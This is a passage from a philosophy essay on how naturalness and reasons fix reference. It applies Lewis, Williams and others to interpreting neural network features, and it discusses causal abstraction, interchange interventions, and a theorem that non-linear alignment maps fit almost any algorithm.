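2. Settle every other question that the language can express, without contradicting anything so far. For example, Fido and Betsy must be different things.
3. Choose a number for each name to refer to, such as 0 for "Fido" and 1 for "Betsy".
4. Let "dog" apply to exactly those numbers whose names the theory counts as dogs. Here, that is only 0.

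Both original sentences are now true, because "dog" applies to 0 but not to 1. The logician Leon Henkin proved that a construction like this works for any consistent theory in a standard formal language. So if our total theory is consistent, we can read all of it as being about numbers.

We never used the ordinary meaning of "dog" in these steps, so we can't assume that the arithmetical interpretation is longer than the ordinary one and have to compare their lengths. Williams considers a community whose total theory leaves open whether there are infinitely many things. For some number n, the theory is compatible with there being exactly n things, and we can interpret it using only the numbers below n. We can specify what each predicate applies to with a finite list, such as "0, 4 or 17". For a realistic theory, the lists would be enormous, but they would contain a finite number of connectives,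 m.

The ordinary interpretation is also very long, because it has to define dogs, tables and people in terms of fundamental particles. It would be even longer in a world just like ours except that quarks consist of smaller particles. If the definition of "dog" mentions quarks a million times, and each mention needs nine more connectives to describe the smaller particles, the definition grows by nine million connectives. But people in that world would find the same sentences obvious, so the lists of numbers would still contain m connectives. With enough layers of particles, the ordinary interpretation would need more than m. In such a world, which Williams calls Pythagorean, the arithmetical interpretation beats the ordinary one.

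This would be worse than indeterminacy. If no other interpretation did better, the word "dog" would definitely refer to numbers, although people there walk their dogs just as we do. It is hard to believe that particles too small to affect people's lives could change what those people are talking about. Our own world might be Pythagorean too, since nobody knows which of the two lengths is greater. So even if "dog" does refer to dogs, Lewis's theory gives us no reason to be confident that it does.

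### Are the numbers really simpler?

Timothy Bays noticed a tension in this argument. It applies only to a total theory compatible with there being finitely many things, but it builds an interpretation out of numbers, of which there are infinitely many. If you accept arithmetic, the argument doesn't apply to your own language, and if you reject it, you have no numbers to build the interpretation from. Williams replies that two people who accept arithmetic can still apply the argument to a third person who has no view about numbers. This seems right, but it means you can't directly use the argument to show that your own words refer to numbers.

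Hawthorne asked whether a world with an extra layer of particles would contain quarks. If being a quark is perfectly natural in our world, it would have to be less natural there, but many philosophers think that a property's naturalness can't vary between worlds. Williams answered that the particles only need to behave like quarks, so that they make up things that behave like people and dogs. The definitions of these things would still become longer with each added layer.

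Drobňák objects more directly that although the arithmetical interpretation fits the total theory whatever the particles are like, its naturalness may still depend on them. An interpretation is more natural the shorter its definition in fundamental terms, so we need to know which terms to use for numbers. Drobňák argues that using fundamental terms from mathematics for one interpretation and from physics for the other is like comparing a high jump in centimetres with one in inches. Both interpretations should therefore use the same physical terms. We would then have to define each number by its role in a larger theory that also mentions physical things. Those definitions would be very long, so the ordinary interpretation would probably be more natural.

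This objection is strong if the privileged language contains no mathematics. However, Lewis wanted the same language to state the laws of nature simply, and physicists normally state laws with numbers. If we allow mathematical terms in the laws, we can't easily exclude them when we measure eligibility. Williams's construction also doesn't need numbers, because it works with any large enough collection of things. We could use fundamental particles, which would satisfy Drobňák's demand for physical terms. But to list the particles that "dog" applies to, we would need a description that distinguishes each one from the rest, and it is unclear how long these descriptions would be.

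### The walk to the fridge

Weatherson argues that the arithmetical interpretation doesn't fit the evidence in the first place, because people act on the sentences they hear as well as accepting them. When O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", Daniels walks to the fridge. The walk makes sense if Daniels wants beer and O'Leary has told him where it is, but not if O'Leary has stated a fact about numbers.

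Michael Morreau objected that Daniels might be using the walk as a complicated sign language to give a sensible reply to O'Leary's mathematical remark. Weatherson answers with a case in which the action takes more effort. After the mayor of New York announced that Lower Manhattan was being evacuated because of a hurricane, Weatherson's family packed up and left with an infant. Nobody would go to that much trouble to make a mathematical point to a mayor who couldn't see them, so an interpretation that attributes such a plan to the family makes them unreasonable for no good reason.

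This seems to me the best reply to the arithmetical interpretation, because it doesn't depend on how we count connectives. But it relies on a much richer notion of use than global descriptivism does. To describe how Daniels uses O'Leary's sentence, we already have to say what he believes and wants. Weatherson accepts this, and concludes that naturalness affects what words mean only through its effect on which beliefs are reasonable. Actions like the walk also don't rule out grue, since any green bottle that Daniels fetches before T is grue too.

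Weatherson's examples are about people, but we can also test the argument on a language model that can only exchange text with a user. If the user types that the beer is in the fridge, the model may reply that it will be cold. On the arithmetical interpretation, both sentences are about numbers, and there is no walk to explain. Morreau's suggestion that the response is just another remark was far-fetched for Daniels, but it is true of the model. We also can't make the response take more effort, since producing one sentence takes about as much work as producing another of the same length.

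The English meanings of a model's words don't settle what the internal states that produced those words represent, which is what researchers want to know when they interpret a feature. People who can act, for example by walking to a fridge, have already settled what English words mean, and that may be enough to settle what the model's text means to its readers.

A robot that fetches the beer is more like Daniels. Suppose its designers trained it to save battery power, and it crosses the house only after someone tells it that the beer is there. If we interpret the robot as responding to a remark about numbers, we can't explain why the trip was worth the power. This argument assumes that the robot has something like goals, which can make its actions reasonable or unreasonable. Someone who denies this can explain the trip by the robot's motors and circuits, and the arithmetical interpretation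 then doesn't make the trip unreasonable.

Weatherson's argument applies better to a program that types commands to delete files or spend money than to a model that only chats. Both produce text rather than movement, so the important difference is that the program's commands can cause losses and their results affect what it receives next.

### Defining shoes

Lewis's measure also assumes that ordinary properties have definitions in physical terms, and nobody knows how to give one for a shoe. Williams admits to having no idea what a microphysical definition of "shoes and string and sealing wax" would look like. Shoes come in many materials and shapes, and roughly all they have in common is that people make them to wear on their feet. A physical definition of shoes would therefore have to include a physical definition of making something for a purpose, and so of intentions. But interpretation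 is supposed to tell us, among other things, what people intend. If we need naturalness to work that out, and a definition of intention to measure naturalness, the account risks being circular.

Colours are difficult too, because surfaces with very different physical structures can all be green. So green would not score 0 in Lewis's language, although it did when we took it as a primitive. A defender of Lewis could reply that we don't need the exact scores, because the obvious definition of grue contains the definition of green, whatever that is, and adds something about blue and T. This is a good reply if green has a finite definition. But if the shortest definition of green is an endless list of physical structures, adding a few connectives doesn't make it any longer, and green ties with grue.

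The reply also doesn't help when neither candidate is built out of the other. Suppose wolves and snow always appear together in the photographs used to test a classifier. A feature that responds when they appear fits "wolf" and "snow" equally well. Snow is frozen water, which is far easier to define in terms of physics than an animal is. Lewis's measure would therefore make "snow" the more eligible interpretation, even if the network had learned to recognise wolves by their ears.

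## Can a preference for natural contents be derived from rationality?

The example of the wolf and the snow suggests that we shouldn't measure naturalness by how easily something can be defined in physics. We could give up that measure and still prefer green to grue if we had another reason to. One possible reason is that a reasonable person who has seen many green emeralds expects the next one to be green. If the correct interpretation of a thinker makes that thinker reasonable, it should attribute beliefs about green rather than grue. Naturalness would then matter to content only because it affects what it is reasonable to believe. Some philosophers think this was Lewis's own view.

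### What Lewis had in mind

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, starts from Lewis's account of language as a set of conventions. English speakers try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and they expect the same of each other, so hearers can treat the sentence as evidence of rain. Such conventions give whole sentences their truth conditions. No further convention makes "London" mean London, and for Lewis a grammar could assign almost anything to the name as long as the sentences kept the right truth conditions. Schwarz finds that naturalness directly affects Lewis's account of language only by helping to settle the truth conditions of sentences too long for anyone to understand.

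Lewis gave naturalness a larger role in his account of thought, but Schwarz doubts that he needed it there either. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. We could say that she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and this could fit everything she sees and does. Lewis would reject this interpretation because its content is so unnatural. But we could also say that Mary wants a saucer of mud and thinks that ordering soup is the way to get one. A saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of soup, so we need a different principle to rule this out, such as that people don't want mud for its own sake. Schwarz suspects that principles like this could rule out the kangaroo soup too.

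If that is right, we need to explain why Lewis wrote in *Putnam's Paradox* as if naturalness helped to fix reference directly. Schwarz thinks Lewis was answering Putnam on Putnam's own terms, since Lewis says in that paper that it would be better to start with thought. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree, and cite letters in which Lewis appeals to natural properties to secure reference. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz replies that the letters are compatible with an indirect role for naturalness. He admits that a footnote in Lewis's *Many, But Almost One* is harder to explain. Lewis says there that some things are by nature more eligible than others as referents, and that the more eligible candidate wins if we do nothing to prevent it.

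The direct theory can imply that people are wrong about what their own words mean in ways they could never discover. *Epistemological Naturalness* (Drobňák 2017) discusses Schwarz's example of a community that eats only root vegetables and one rare mushroom, and applies to both a word used much as we use "food". Root vegetables alone form a more natural category, so if the difference in naturalness is large enough, the word means only root vegetables, and everyone who calls the mushroom food is mistaken. A defender of the direct theory can say that fit outweighs eligibility in this case. But the defender then has to explain why, and the obvious explanation is that these people have good reason to group together the things they can eat.

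### Similarity and projection

Weatherson agrees with Schwarz that naturalness has only an indirect role, through its effect on which beliefs are reasonable, but thinks this role is important. Weatherson also says that "natural" has two meanings, which Lewis did not separate. A property is metaphysically natural if it makes the things that have it objectively similar and appears in the simplest statement of the laws of nature. It is epistemically natural if it is projectible, meaning we can reasonably generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones.

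Metaphysical naturalness is neither necessary nor sufficient for reasonable generalisation. We easily generalise about colours, although they have no simple physical basis and don't appear in the laws of physics. Being an electron is as metaphysically natural as almost any property, but Weatherson doubts that someone who had measured one electron's mass could reasonably conclude anything about the next one without already knowing that electrons form a natural kind.

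Another of Weatherson's examples concerns whole beliefs. On Lewis's view, to believe that all emeralds are green is to take oneself to have the property of being in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has this property, so things that share it need not be similar in any real way. The same is true of being in a world where all emeralds are grue. Metaphysical naturalness therefore gives little or no reason to prefer either belief. But we need much less evidence to reasonably believe that all emeralds are green, and Weatherson concludes that this epistemic difference is what supports the green interpretation.

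Weatherson argues that nobody can do without a ranking of properties by epistemic naturalness. Suppose that observing 500 green emeralds gave us equal reason to project every property they share. They share the property of being green if observed so far and blue otherwise, as well as the similar properties with red or purple in place of blue. We would then have as much reason to expect the next emerald to be blue, red or purple as green, so we could never learn anything about the colour of emeralds we haven't seen. The same argument applies to every other subject.

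Weatherson still recommends the direct theory as a shortcut for working out what particular words mean, because it usually gives the right answer. Drobňák objects that we can't assume the two kinds of naturalness agree, since nobody has said how to measure and compare the epistemic kind. The example of wolves and snow supports the objection, because snow is much simpler in physical terms, but we can reasonably generalise about both.

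### Five hundred emeralds

In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams turns the indirect role of naturalness into an explicit theory of mental content. A formally rational person may still want a saucer of mud for its own sake, not care what happens to them on future Tuesdays, or conclude after an ordinary day that the world will explode tomorrow. Williams says such people fail to respond to the reasons they have. There is no reason to want mud for its own sake, and an ordinary day is no evidence that the world will explode.

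According to substantive radical interpretation, the correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which the agent responds best to reasons for belief and action, as well as being formally rational. We can then derive the green interpretation in five steps:

1. After a systematic search, an agent has seen 500 emeralds, all of them green, and concludes that all emeralds are G. We want to know what the concept G stands for.
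2. G could stand for green or for grue. Either way, the agent has generalised from 500 cases to all.
3. The 500 emeralds give the agent reason to believe that all emeralds are green, but no reason to believe that all emeralds are grue.
4. The agent therefore responds better to reasons if G stands for green.
5. The correct interpretation makes the agent respond best to reasons, so, other things equal, G stands for green.

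The argument depends mainly on the third step, which is a claim about evidence rather than meaning. It does not require counting connectives or choosing a privileged language. It favours projectible properties, whether or not they are natural in the metaphysical sense.

To reach Lewis's conclusion that metaphysically natural properties are reference magnets, Williams needs a further premise, which he calls "Inductive Metaphysical Privilege". It holds that the more metaphysically natural a property is, the more reason we have, other things equal, to generalise about it. Williams calls the premise contentious, and Weatherson's examples of colours and electrons count against it. Someone who shares Goodman's view of projectibility would also reject it, because that view traces projectibility to the generalisations people have actually made rather than to the structure of the world.

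An interpreter who only wants to exclude grue can leave this premise out, and including it may make the interpretation worse. If naturalness means having a short definition in physics, the premise gives us more reason to generalise about snow than about wolves, and "snow" again becomes the better interpretation of the classifier's feature. Williams thinks that any credible version of the premise must allow that a great many properties are projectible, and that induction alone will not choose among them. That version favours neither "wolves" nor "snow", which is better than favouring the wrong one.

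### Concepts with other jobs

The direct theory favours natural properties as the contents of every word and concept. On Williams's theory, how strongly they are favoured depends on how the agent uses the concept. The derivation assumes that the agent generalises with G, and without that assumption we have no reason to prefer a projectible content for G.

A philosopher who has the concept "grue" and has seen 500 emeralds that are both green and grue might call them all grue but refuse to conclude that the remaining emeralds are grue. This refusal is sensible if the concept stands for grue, but it would ignore excellent evidence if the concept stood for green. The theory therefore counts against a projectible content for this concept. Drobňák uses the same word as a counterexample to the direct theory, since everything people have called grue so far is also green, yet "grue" clearly doesn't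 mean green.

The same can be true of a feature in a neural network. Suppose a network has memorised 500 training pictures, all of mushrooms, and one feature is active for exactly those pictures. Its trainers then teach it that 300 of them show poisonous species. If the network is then no more likely to label the other 200 as poisonous, "mushroom" is a poor interpretation of the feature, even though mushrooms are a far more natural category than a list of pictures. "One of these 500 pictures" makes better sense of how the network uses the feature, so a researcher who always tried the most natural label first would get it wrong.

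Some concepts are used for purposes that have little to do with induction. Williams's main example is moral wrongness. Sally blames people for acts that she judges to be wrong and inexcusable, and she doesn't blame them for acts that she judges not to be wrong. Williams assumes for the sake of argument that an act is wrong if it violates Kant's categorical imperative, roughly the rule that we should act only in ways that we could will everyone to act. Sally is a utilitarian who believes that an act is wrong if it fails to produce the most pleasure. On that assumption, her theory of what makes acts wrong is false, but her concept still stands for wrongness, because wrongness is a good reason for blame and failing to produce the most pleasure is not.

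Metaphysical naturalness would not give this result reliably. Suppose a community of egoists blames people for failing to serve their own interests. Serving one's own interests might be a basic notion in economics, and so as natural as anything in ethics. It also fits what the egoists say about right and wrong better than the categorical imperative does. The direct theory therefore implies that they aren't talking about wrongness, though they seem to disagree with Kant about what is wrong.

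We could apply this approach to the wolf and snow example. If the classifier's feature sets off an alarm that protects sheep, the alarm makes sense if the feature stands for wolves but not if it stands for snow. But a concept's different roles can support conflicting interpretations. Williams imagines Suzy, who, like Sally, blames people for acts she judges wrong. Suzy, however, automatically judges an act wrong if it fails to produce the most pleasure, and she didn't reach this view by argument. One interpretation of her concept makes her blame reasonable, while the other makes her judgements reasonable. Williams accepts that the concept has no determinate content. A feature that sets off a wolf alarm but responds only to snow looks more like Suzy's concept than Sally's.

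### Whose reasons?

Subjective Bayesians think any starting credences are reasonable as long as they obey the laws of probability, so they reject the third step of the emerald argument. Suppose Ann and Ben each begin with the hypotheses that all emeralds are green, that all are grue, and that emeralds come in many colours at random.

| | Ann, before | Ann, after | Ben, before | Ben, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
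| All green | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| All grue | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Random colours | 0.90 | about 0 | 0.90 | about 0 |

Before T, they see 500 green emeralds. This would be extremely unlikely if the colours were random, so the probability of that hypothesis drops to almost zero. The other two hypotheses both made this evidence certain, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, 9 to 1 for Ann and 1 to 9 for Ben. The subjective Bayesian sees nothing wrong with either Ann or Ben. Williams agrees that anyone who takes this view should reject the derivation, because it depends on substantive, disputable claims about evidence.

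Weatherson argues that we can't do without epistemic naturalness, but his argument doesn't settle the matter, because a subjective Bayesian can say that Ann does learn about unseen emeralds, given her priors. This answer doesn't help an interpreter, who is trying to find out whether an agent is like Ann or like Ben when Ann and Ben may have all the same evidence and behaviour. A subjective Bayesian must therefore accept that there is often no fact about which one the agent resembles, or find a constraint on content that has nothing to do with being reasonable.

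Chalmers has a different reason to doubt that induction helps determine content. We can easily imagine agents who don't learn from experience, or who expect the opposite of what they have seen. They would behave oddly, but we would know what they believed. It is much harder to imagine someone who accepts "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" but regularly rejects "the match is off". Chalmers concludes that deduction and means-end reasoning matter to content in a way that induction does not. He also objects that contents inherited from perception make the appeal to reasons unnecessary. Williams (2021) answers in *Reply to Critics* that perception may leave open rivals like the schmetre.

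Chalmers is right that such agents are possible, but the theory allows for them. It has us interpret an agent as being as reasonable as the facts permit, which is sometimes not very reasonable. If a gambler bets heavily on black after every run of red, we have to attribute a strange expectation to explain the bets. Someone who says "all emeralds are green" and behaves like everyone else gives us no such evidence, so attributing a belief about grue to them would add an error without explaining any of their behavior.

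Imogen Dickie challenges the link Williams draws between reasons and the way the world works. Williams argued that grue-like properties make bad contents because they can't figure in genuine explanations. Dickie imagines that Sally watches balls in flight and concludes that red balls turn upwards. In fact, a demon is hitting the balls on a whim, regardless of their colour. If demons interfere with everything else too, redness explains no more in this world than a grue-like variant does. Williams then seems to have no reason to interpret Sally as thinking about red, or about anything else in particular. But Dickie thinks Sally's thought is clearly about the ball she is watching.

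Williams replies that Sally reasons well from misleading data. A good explanation has to be simple, predict the data and use properties of a kind that can explain things, but it doesn't have to be true. "Red balls turn upwards" meets this standard, while its grue-like counterpart does not. Dickie could insist that the properties must actually explain something in Sally's own world. Williams then draws on Alvin Plantinga's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a properly working system that aims at truth and usually reaches it in normal circumstances. Williams adds that in a normal world, every property that can explain things does explain something. The demon's world is therefore abnormal, even for people who have always lived there.

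This saves the theory, but only through an unusual definition of "normal". It is more natural to say that a creature's normal circumstances are those in which it or its ancestors developed. If Sally's ancestors also lived in the demon's world, then that world is normal for her by this standard, and Dickie's objection succeeds. The choice of definition also matters for networks. If engineers train a network in a video game where balls move at random, it is unclear whether its normal circumstances are those of the game or those of the outside world.

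### What the argument needs from a network

To apply the emerald argument to a network, we first need something that counts as its evidence. For Williams, a perceptual state is evidence of something red because its function is to be produced by red things. Training adjusts a network's weights according to how well it performs, much as natural selection favours useful organs, so some of its features plausibly have functions too. Adam Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, instead suggests that reasons for belief come at least partly from conscious experience, and mentions the view that only conscious beings have such reasons. If that view is correct and a classifier is not conscious, no interpretation makes it more responsive to reasons than any other, and the emerald argument cannot be applied to it.

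Williams answers that reasons for belief require a system with the function of producing true beliefs. If a perfect duplicate of Sally formed by chance in an empty universe, none of its parts would have functions, so it would have no reasons to believe anything, however vivid its experiences were. On this account, a network could have reasons for belief without being conscious, but only if its training aims at something like truth. That aim is fairly clear for a classifier rewarded for correct labels, but less clear for a language model, which developers train first to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of.

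We also need a part of the network whose role we can examine. Pautz (2021) objected to Williams's earlier requirement that a thinker have a separate inner state for each belief. Imagine a twin of one of our early ancestors, with the same experiences and behaviour, whose brain is a network that we can't divide into such states. When the twin sees a tomato and reaches for it, surely the twin believes that something red and round is there. Williams conceded the point and now holds that the form of an interpretation should suit the thinker's architecture, whether that resembles sentences, maps or something else. He mentions future general AI as a case his theory should cover. However, the emerald argument depends on what an agent does with one concept. In a network with no separable feature for G, we could still ask what the whole system believes, but not whether it generalises with G.

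The network also has to generalise, and an ordinary image classifier barely does so after training. It processes each photograph separately, its weights stay the same, and it never concludes anything about all emeralds. It did change in response to examples during training, but we could regard training as something that happened to the network, much as evolution gave some animals a fear of snakes without any of them reasoning their way to it.

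A language model in conversation is closer to the agent with the emeralds. Suppose a user says that six green minerals from an invented planet are toxic and asks about a seventh. If the model's green feature helps produce the answer that the seventh is probably toxic too, the model has both received the evidence and generalised from it while running. The argument then gives us a reason to interpret that feature as green. It gives no such reason for a feature in the same model that only tracks where a quotation began.

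Finally, we need to know what the network has reason to believe. Williams points out that our theories of justification are designed for human beings, and that predictions about an alien mind would need an account of alien rationality, which we don't have. Image classifiers, for example, can detect patterns that people can't. If such a pattern accompanied the label "panda" in 500 photographs, a network might have excellent reason to expect the label to accompany it again. The argument would then favour a content for which we have no word, and we couldn't object that people would never project such a property.

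Someone who doesn't want to attribute reasons to a classifier could instead say that the correct interpretation is the one on which the network does its job best. This standard is easier to apply, but it doesn't decide between green and grue, because only the third step's claim about evidence favored green.

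## Can the inside of a network be read as anything at all?

So far, the evidence about what a feature stands for has mostly been a record of what activates it. Researchers can also change a network's activations while it runs and see how the output changes. This matters because a network may contain information it never uses, which a probe would still find. These interventions rule out bizarre interpretations only if we limit how an interpretation may translate between the network's states and the contents we assign to them.

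### Swapping part of a computation

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. An algorithm here is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. An alignment map translates the network's internal states into values of those variables. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always affects the output in the same way as making the matching change inside the network.

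In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of symbols and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm first works out whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are the same.

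The following small network, simplified from one that they built by hand, does the task when each symbol is 0 or 1. It has four internal units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

It outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄. Under an obvious alignment map, the first pair matches when h₁ = h₂, and the second pair matches when h₃ = h₄.

We can test this map with an interchange intervention. We run the network on a base input and a source input, then run it on the base input again while copying in part of its internal state from the source run.

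| Run | Input pairs | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no |
| Source | (0, 1) and (0, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | no |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from source | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | yes |

In the algorithm, the same swap sets B₁ to "doesn't match", its value for the source input. B₂ is also "doesn't match" for the base input, so the algorithm, like the network, outputs "yes", and the map passes the test. A map on which h₁ alone stores B₁ would fail, because we would copy only h₁, which is 0 in both runs, and the network would still output "no".

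Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such trials in which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. In a task with two equally common answers, guessing scores about 50%.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier trained a network on this task and could not find B₁ and B₂ in separate groups of units, but they did find them after rotating the space of activations. More generally, an alignment map can reversibly rewrite a layer's list of activations as a new list of the same length. Researchers assign some entries of the new list to B₁ and others to B₂, swap those entries, and convert the result back into activations. They usually find the map by training it until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's.

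### Any algorithm in almost any network

Geiger and colleagues also describe a system that seems not to use the algorithm. Its first inner unit, D₁, is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't. Its second unit, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four symbols, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The system copies D₂ to its output and ignores D₁. No unit records whether the second pair matches.

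But we can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 when they differ. For the base input above, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₂ is 0, which is correct. Suppose we change B₁ to 0 and keep B₂ at 0. D₁ must become 0, and D₂ must still differ from it, so D₂ must become 1. The output changes to "yes", which matches the algorithm. This works because "changing B₁" includes writing the new answer into D₂.

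Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a trick of this kind is nearly always available. If alignment maps can be any reversible functions on each layer, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

1. **Countable inputs.** We could list all the possible inputs one after another, as we can with texts or with digital images of a given size.
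2. **Input-injectivity.** Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. **Output-surjectivity.** For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations makes the network give that answer, without a tie.
4. **Enough room.** The network has a separate unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
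5. **Agreement of outputs.** The network gives the correct answer, and so the algorithm's answer, for every input.

The theorem covers only swaps that insert values some input produces, perhaps after earlier swaps. Researchers normally use only such swaps anyway.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The map first replaces each list of activations that can occur with a code in which every entry identifies the whole list. For example, it might turn the activations for input 17 into (17, 17, 17) and those for input 42 into (42, 42, 42). There are enough codes because only countably many lists can occur, while there are uncountably many real numbers. Because the network is input-injective, each entry also identifies the input. The entry assigned to B₁ is therefore enough to work out the value of B₁, whatever variable B₁ is.

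Next, suppose we copy B₁'s entry from input 42 into the code for input 17. This gives (42, 17, 17), which no input produces by itself. The algorithm has a definite answer for the case where B₁ is as it would be for input 42 and the rest is as it would be for input 17. The map translates the combination back into an unused list of activations that makes the network give this answer. Output-surjectivity guarantees that at least one list gives this answer. Very small changes to that list don't alter the answer, so uncountably many lists give it, and the map never runs out of unused ones.

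If we swap nothing, the map translates the activations into a code and back without changing them, so the network gives its usual answer. This is why the proof needs the fifth condition.

The resulting map is essentially a giant table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues argue that these requirements are modest, and prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely keep their inputs distinct when their weights are random.

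### Finding algorithms in untrained networks

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps. They first used a version of the matching task in which each symbol is a list of four numbers. Their networks had three layers of 16 units and, after training, answered more than 99% of cases correctly. They compared maps that use individual units, linear maps such as rotations, and non-linear maps made from a reversible neural network. For each algorithm, they generated 1.28 million swaps for training and 10,000 new ones for testing.

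With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that computes B₁ and B₂ dropped substantially in the third layer, as if those variables were no longer easily available there. Accuracy was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, and the most complex maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. Simpler maps gradually scored higher as training went on.

For one algorithm, accuracy stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. That algorithm copies the first symbol and then does everything else in a single step. The researchers suspected that their non-linear maps were too weak to learn the required table. When they reduced the training set to 1,000 swaps, a map scored over 99% on those same swaps, so it could at least memorise a small table.

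The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. Given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm outputs the other name. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights.

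The researchers also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training began. Less complex non-linear maps became perfect later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

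The perfect scores on untrained models don't contradict the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. No map can make an untrained model fully implement the algorithm, because without a swap the map changes nothing and the model gives its usual wrong answers. But these accuracy scores count only trials with a swap, where the map can put the model into a state that produces the right answer. A score of 100% can therefore reflect the map's ability to do the task rather than the model's. Including trials without a swap would show whether the model can do the task itself.

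### A model-theoretic argument for networks?

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem with arguments by Putnam and John Searle that physical systems trivially implement computations if implementation is defined loosely enough. The theorem also resembles Putnam's arguments about reference, which neither Geiger and colleagues nor Sutter and colleagues discuss.

| | Language | Network |
|---|---|---|
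| Interpretation | An assignment of referents to words | An algorithm and an alignment map |
| Fit | Accepted sentences come out true | Answers after swaps match the algorithm's |
| Deviant interpretation | "Dragon" applies to a pebble | The map looks up the algorithm's answers |
| Eligibility | Short definitions in a privileged language | Simple maps, such as linear ones |

An alignment map and its reverse cancel out when we swap nothing, just as the changes to names and predicates cancelled out in the permutation of the three cities. The theorem is even closer to the model-theoretic argument. A total theory could fail to be true of the pebbles only if it was inconsistent or needed more things than there were pebbles. Similarly, once the technical conditions hold, an algorithm can fail to fit a network only if it gives different answers from the network or needs more units than the network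 has.

A causal requirement helps less here. A genuine causal theory of reference excludes the permuted cities, and Chalmers had hoped to exclude trivial implementations by requiring the causal relations among a system's parts to match those in the computation. But the theorem's maps meet a requirement of this kind. Lewis replied to "just more theory" that a causal constraint must actually hold. It does hold here, since the swaps change the network's answers, but the map determines what counts as changing B₁.

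In another respect, the theorem is less radical than Putnam's arguments. Putnam reinterpreted every word, while the theorem assumes a fixed interpretation of the inputs and outputs and varies only the interpretation of what lies between them. Its deviant interpretations also change which states carry a variable, not what the variable stands for. If researchers rename a classifier's variable from "the object is green" to "the object is grue", the map, the swaps and the accuracy all stay the same before T. No restriction on alignment maps can distinguish these two contents, so we would need a further constraint even if we knew which map was correct.

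### Why only linear maps?

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, in which each new entry is a weighted sum of the old activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. The restriction is an eligibility constraint because it excludes interpretations for a reason other than poor fit.

A good constraint should favour the algorithm that a network really uses. Sutter and colleagues tested this with a task on three pairs of symbols. The answer is "yes" if the first and second pairs both match, or if the second and third both do. One algorithm computes these two conditions separately. Another computes whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the others does. The researchers trained some networks to store the first algorithm's variables in particular units, and others to store the second's.

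Linear maps scored perfectly for the algorithm that the researchers had trained the networks to use. For the other algorithm, they scored about 75% on the first set of networks and about 65% on the second. With non-linear maps, the differences almost disappeared. This is good evidence that a difference can show up with linear maps but not with unrestricted ones. But the test favoured linear maps, because the researchers had trained the networks to keep each variable in its own units, and a linear map can always pick out particular units.

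A more general justification is that a layer typically starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum reveals. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) offers a theory of how training produces linear representations. The theory gives exact solutions for simplified linear networks, and its main qualitative predictions held in experiments that relaxed those simplifications. But it is still difficult to extend to deep non-linear networks, such as language models.

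There are also counterexamples. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that Róbert Csordás and others trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of an activation pattern stored which symbol it was, while its order of magnitude stored the symbol's position. Suppose, in a simplified version, that an A in first position adds 100 to a network's "A" score and an A in second position adds 10, and that B works the same way with its own score. The "A" scores of the four two-letter sequences are then:

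| Sequence | BB | BA | AB | AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" score | 0 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The second letter alternates between B and A as the score rises, so no single cut-off separates the sequences that end in A from those that end in B. Using the "B" score as well doesn't help, because it is always 110 minus the "A" score. A linear map therefore can't recover the second letter, although anyone can read it off the digits.

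Language models provide less clear-cut cases. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These shapes need more than one dimension, but a linear map may still find the space that contains them. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly. That is a reason to try linear maps first, but linearity shouldn't be a requirement for an interpretation to be correct, since the sequence-copying networks do store the second letter.

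Which maps count as linear also depends on the choice of coordinates, much as the length of a definition depends on the choice of primitives. If we described each activation by its cube, different maps would count as linear. The best reason to use the original activations is that the network itself adds them.

### Charging for complexity

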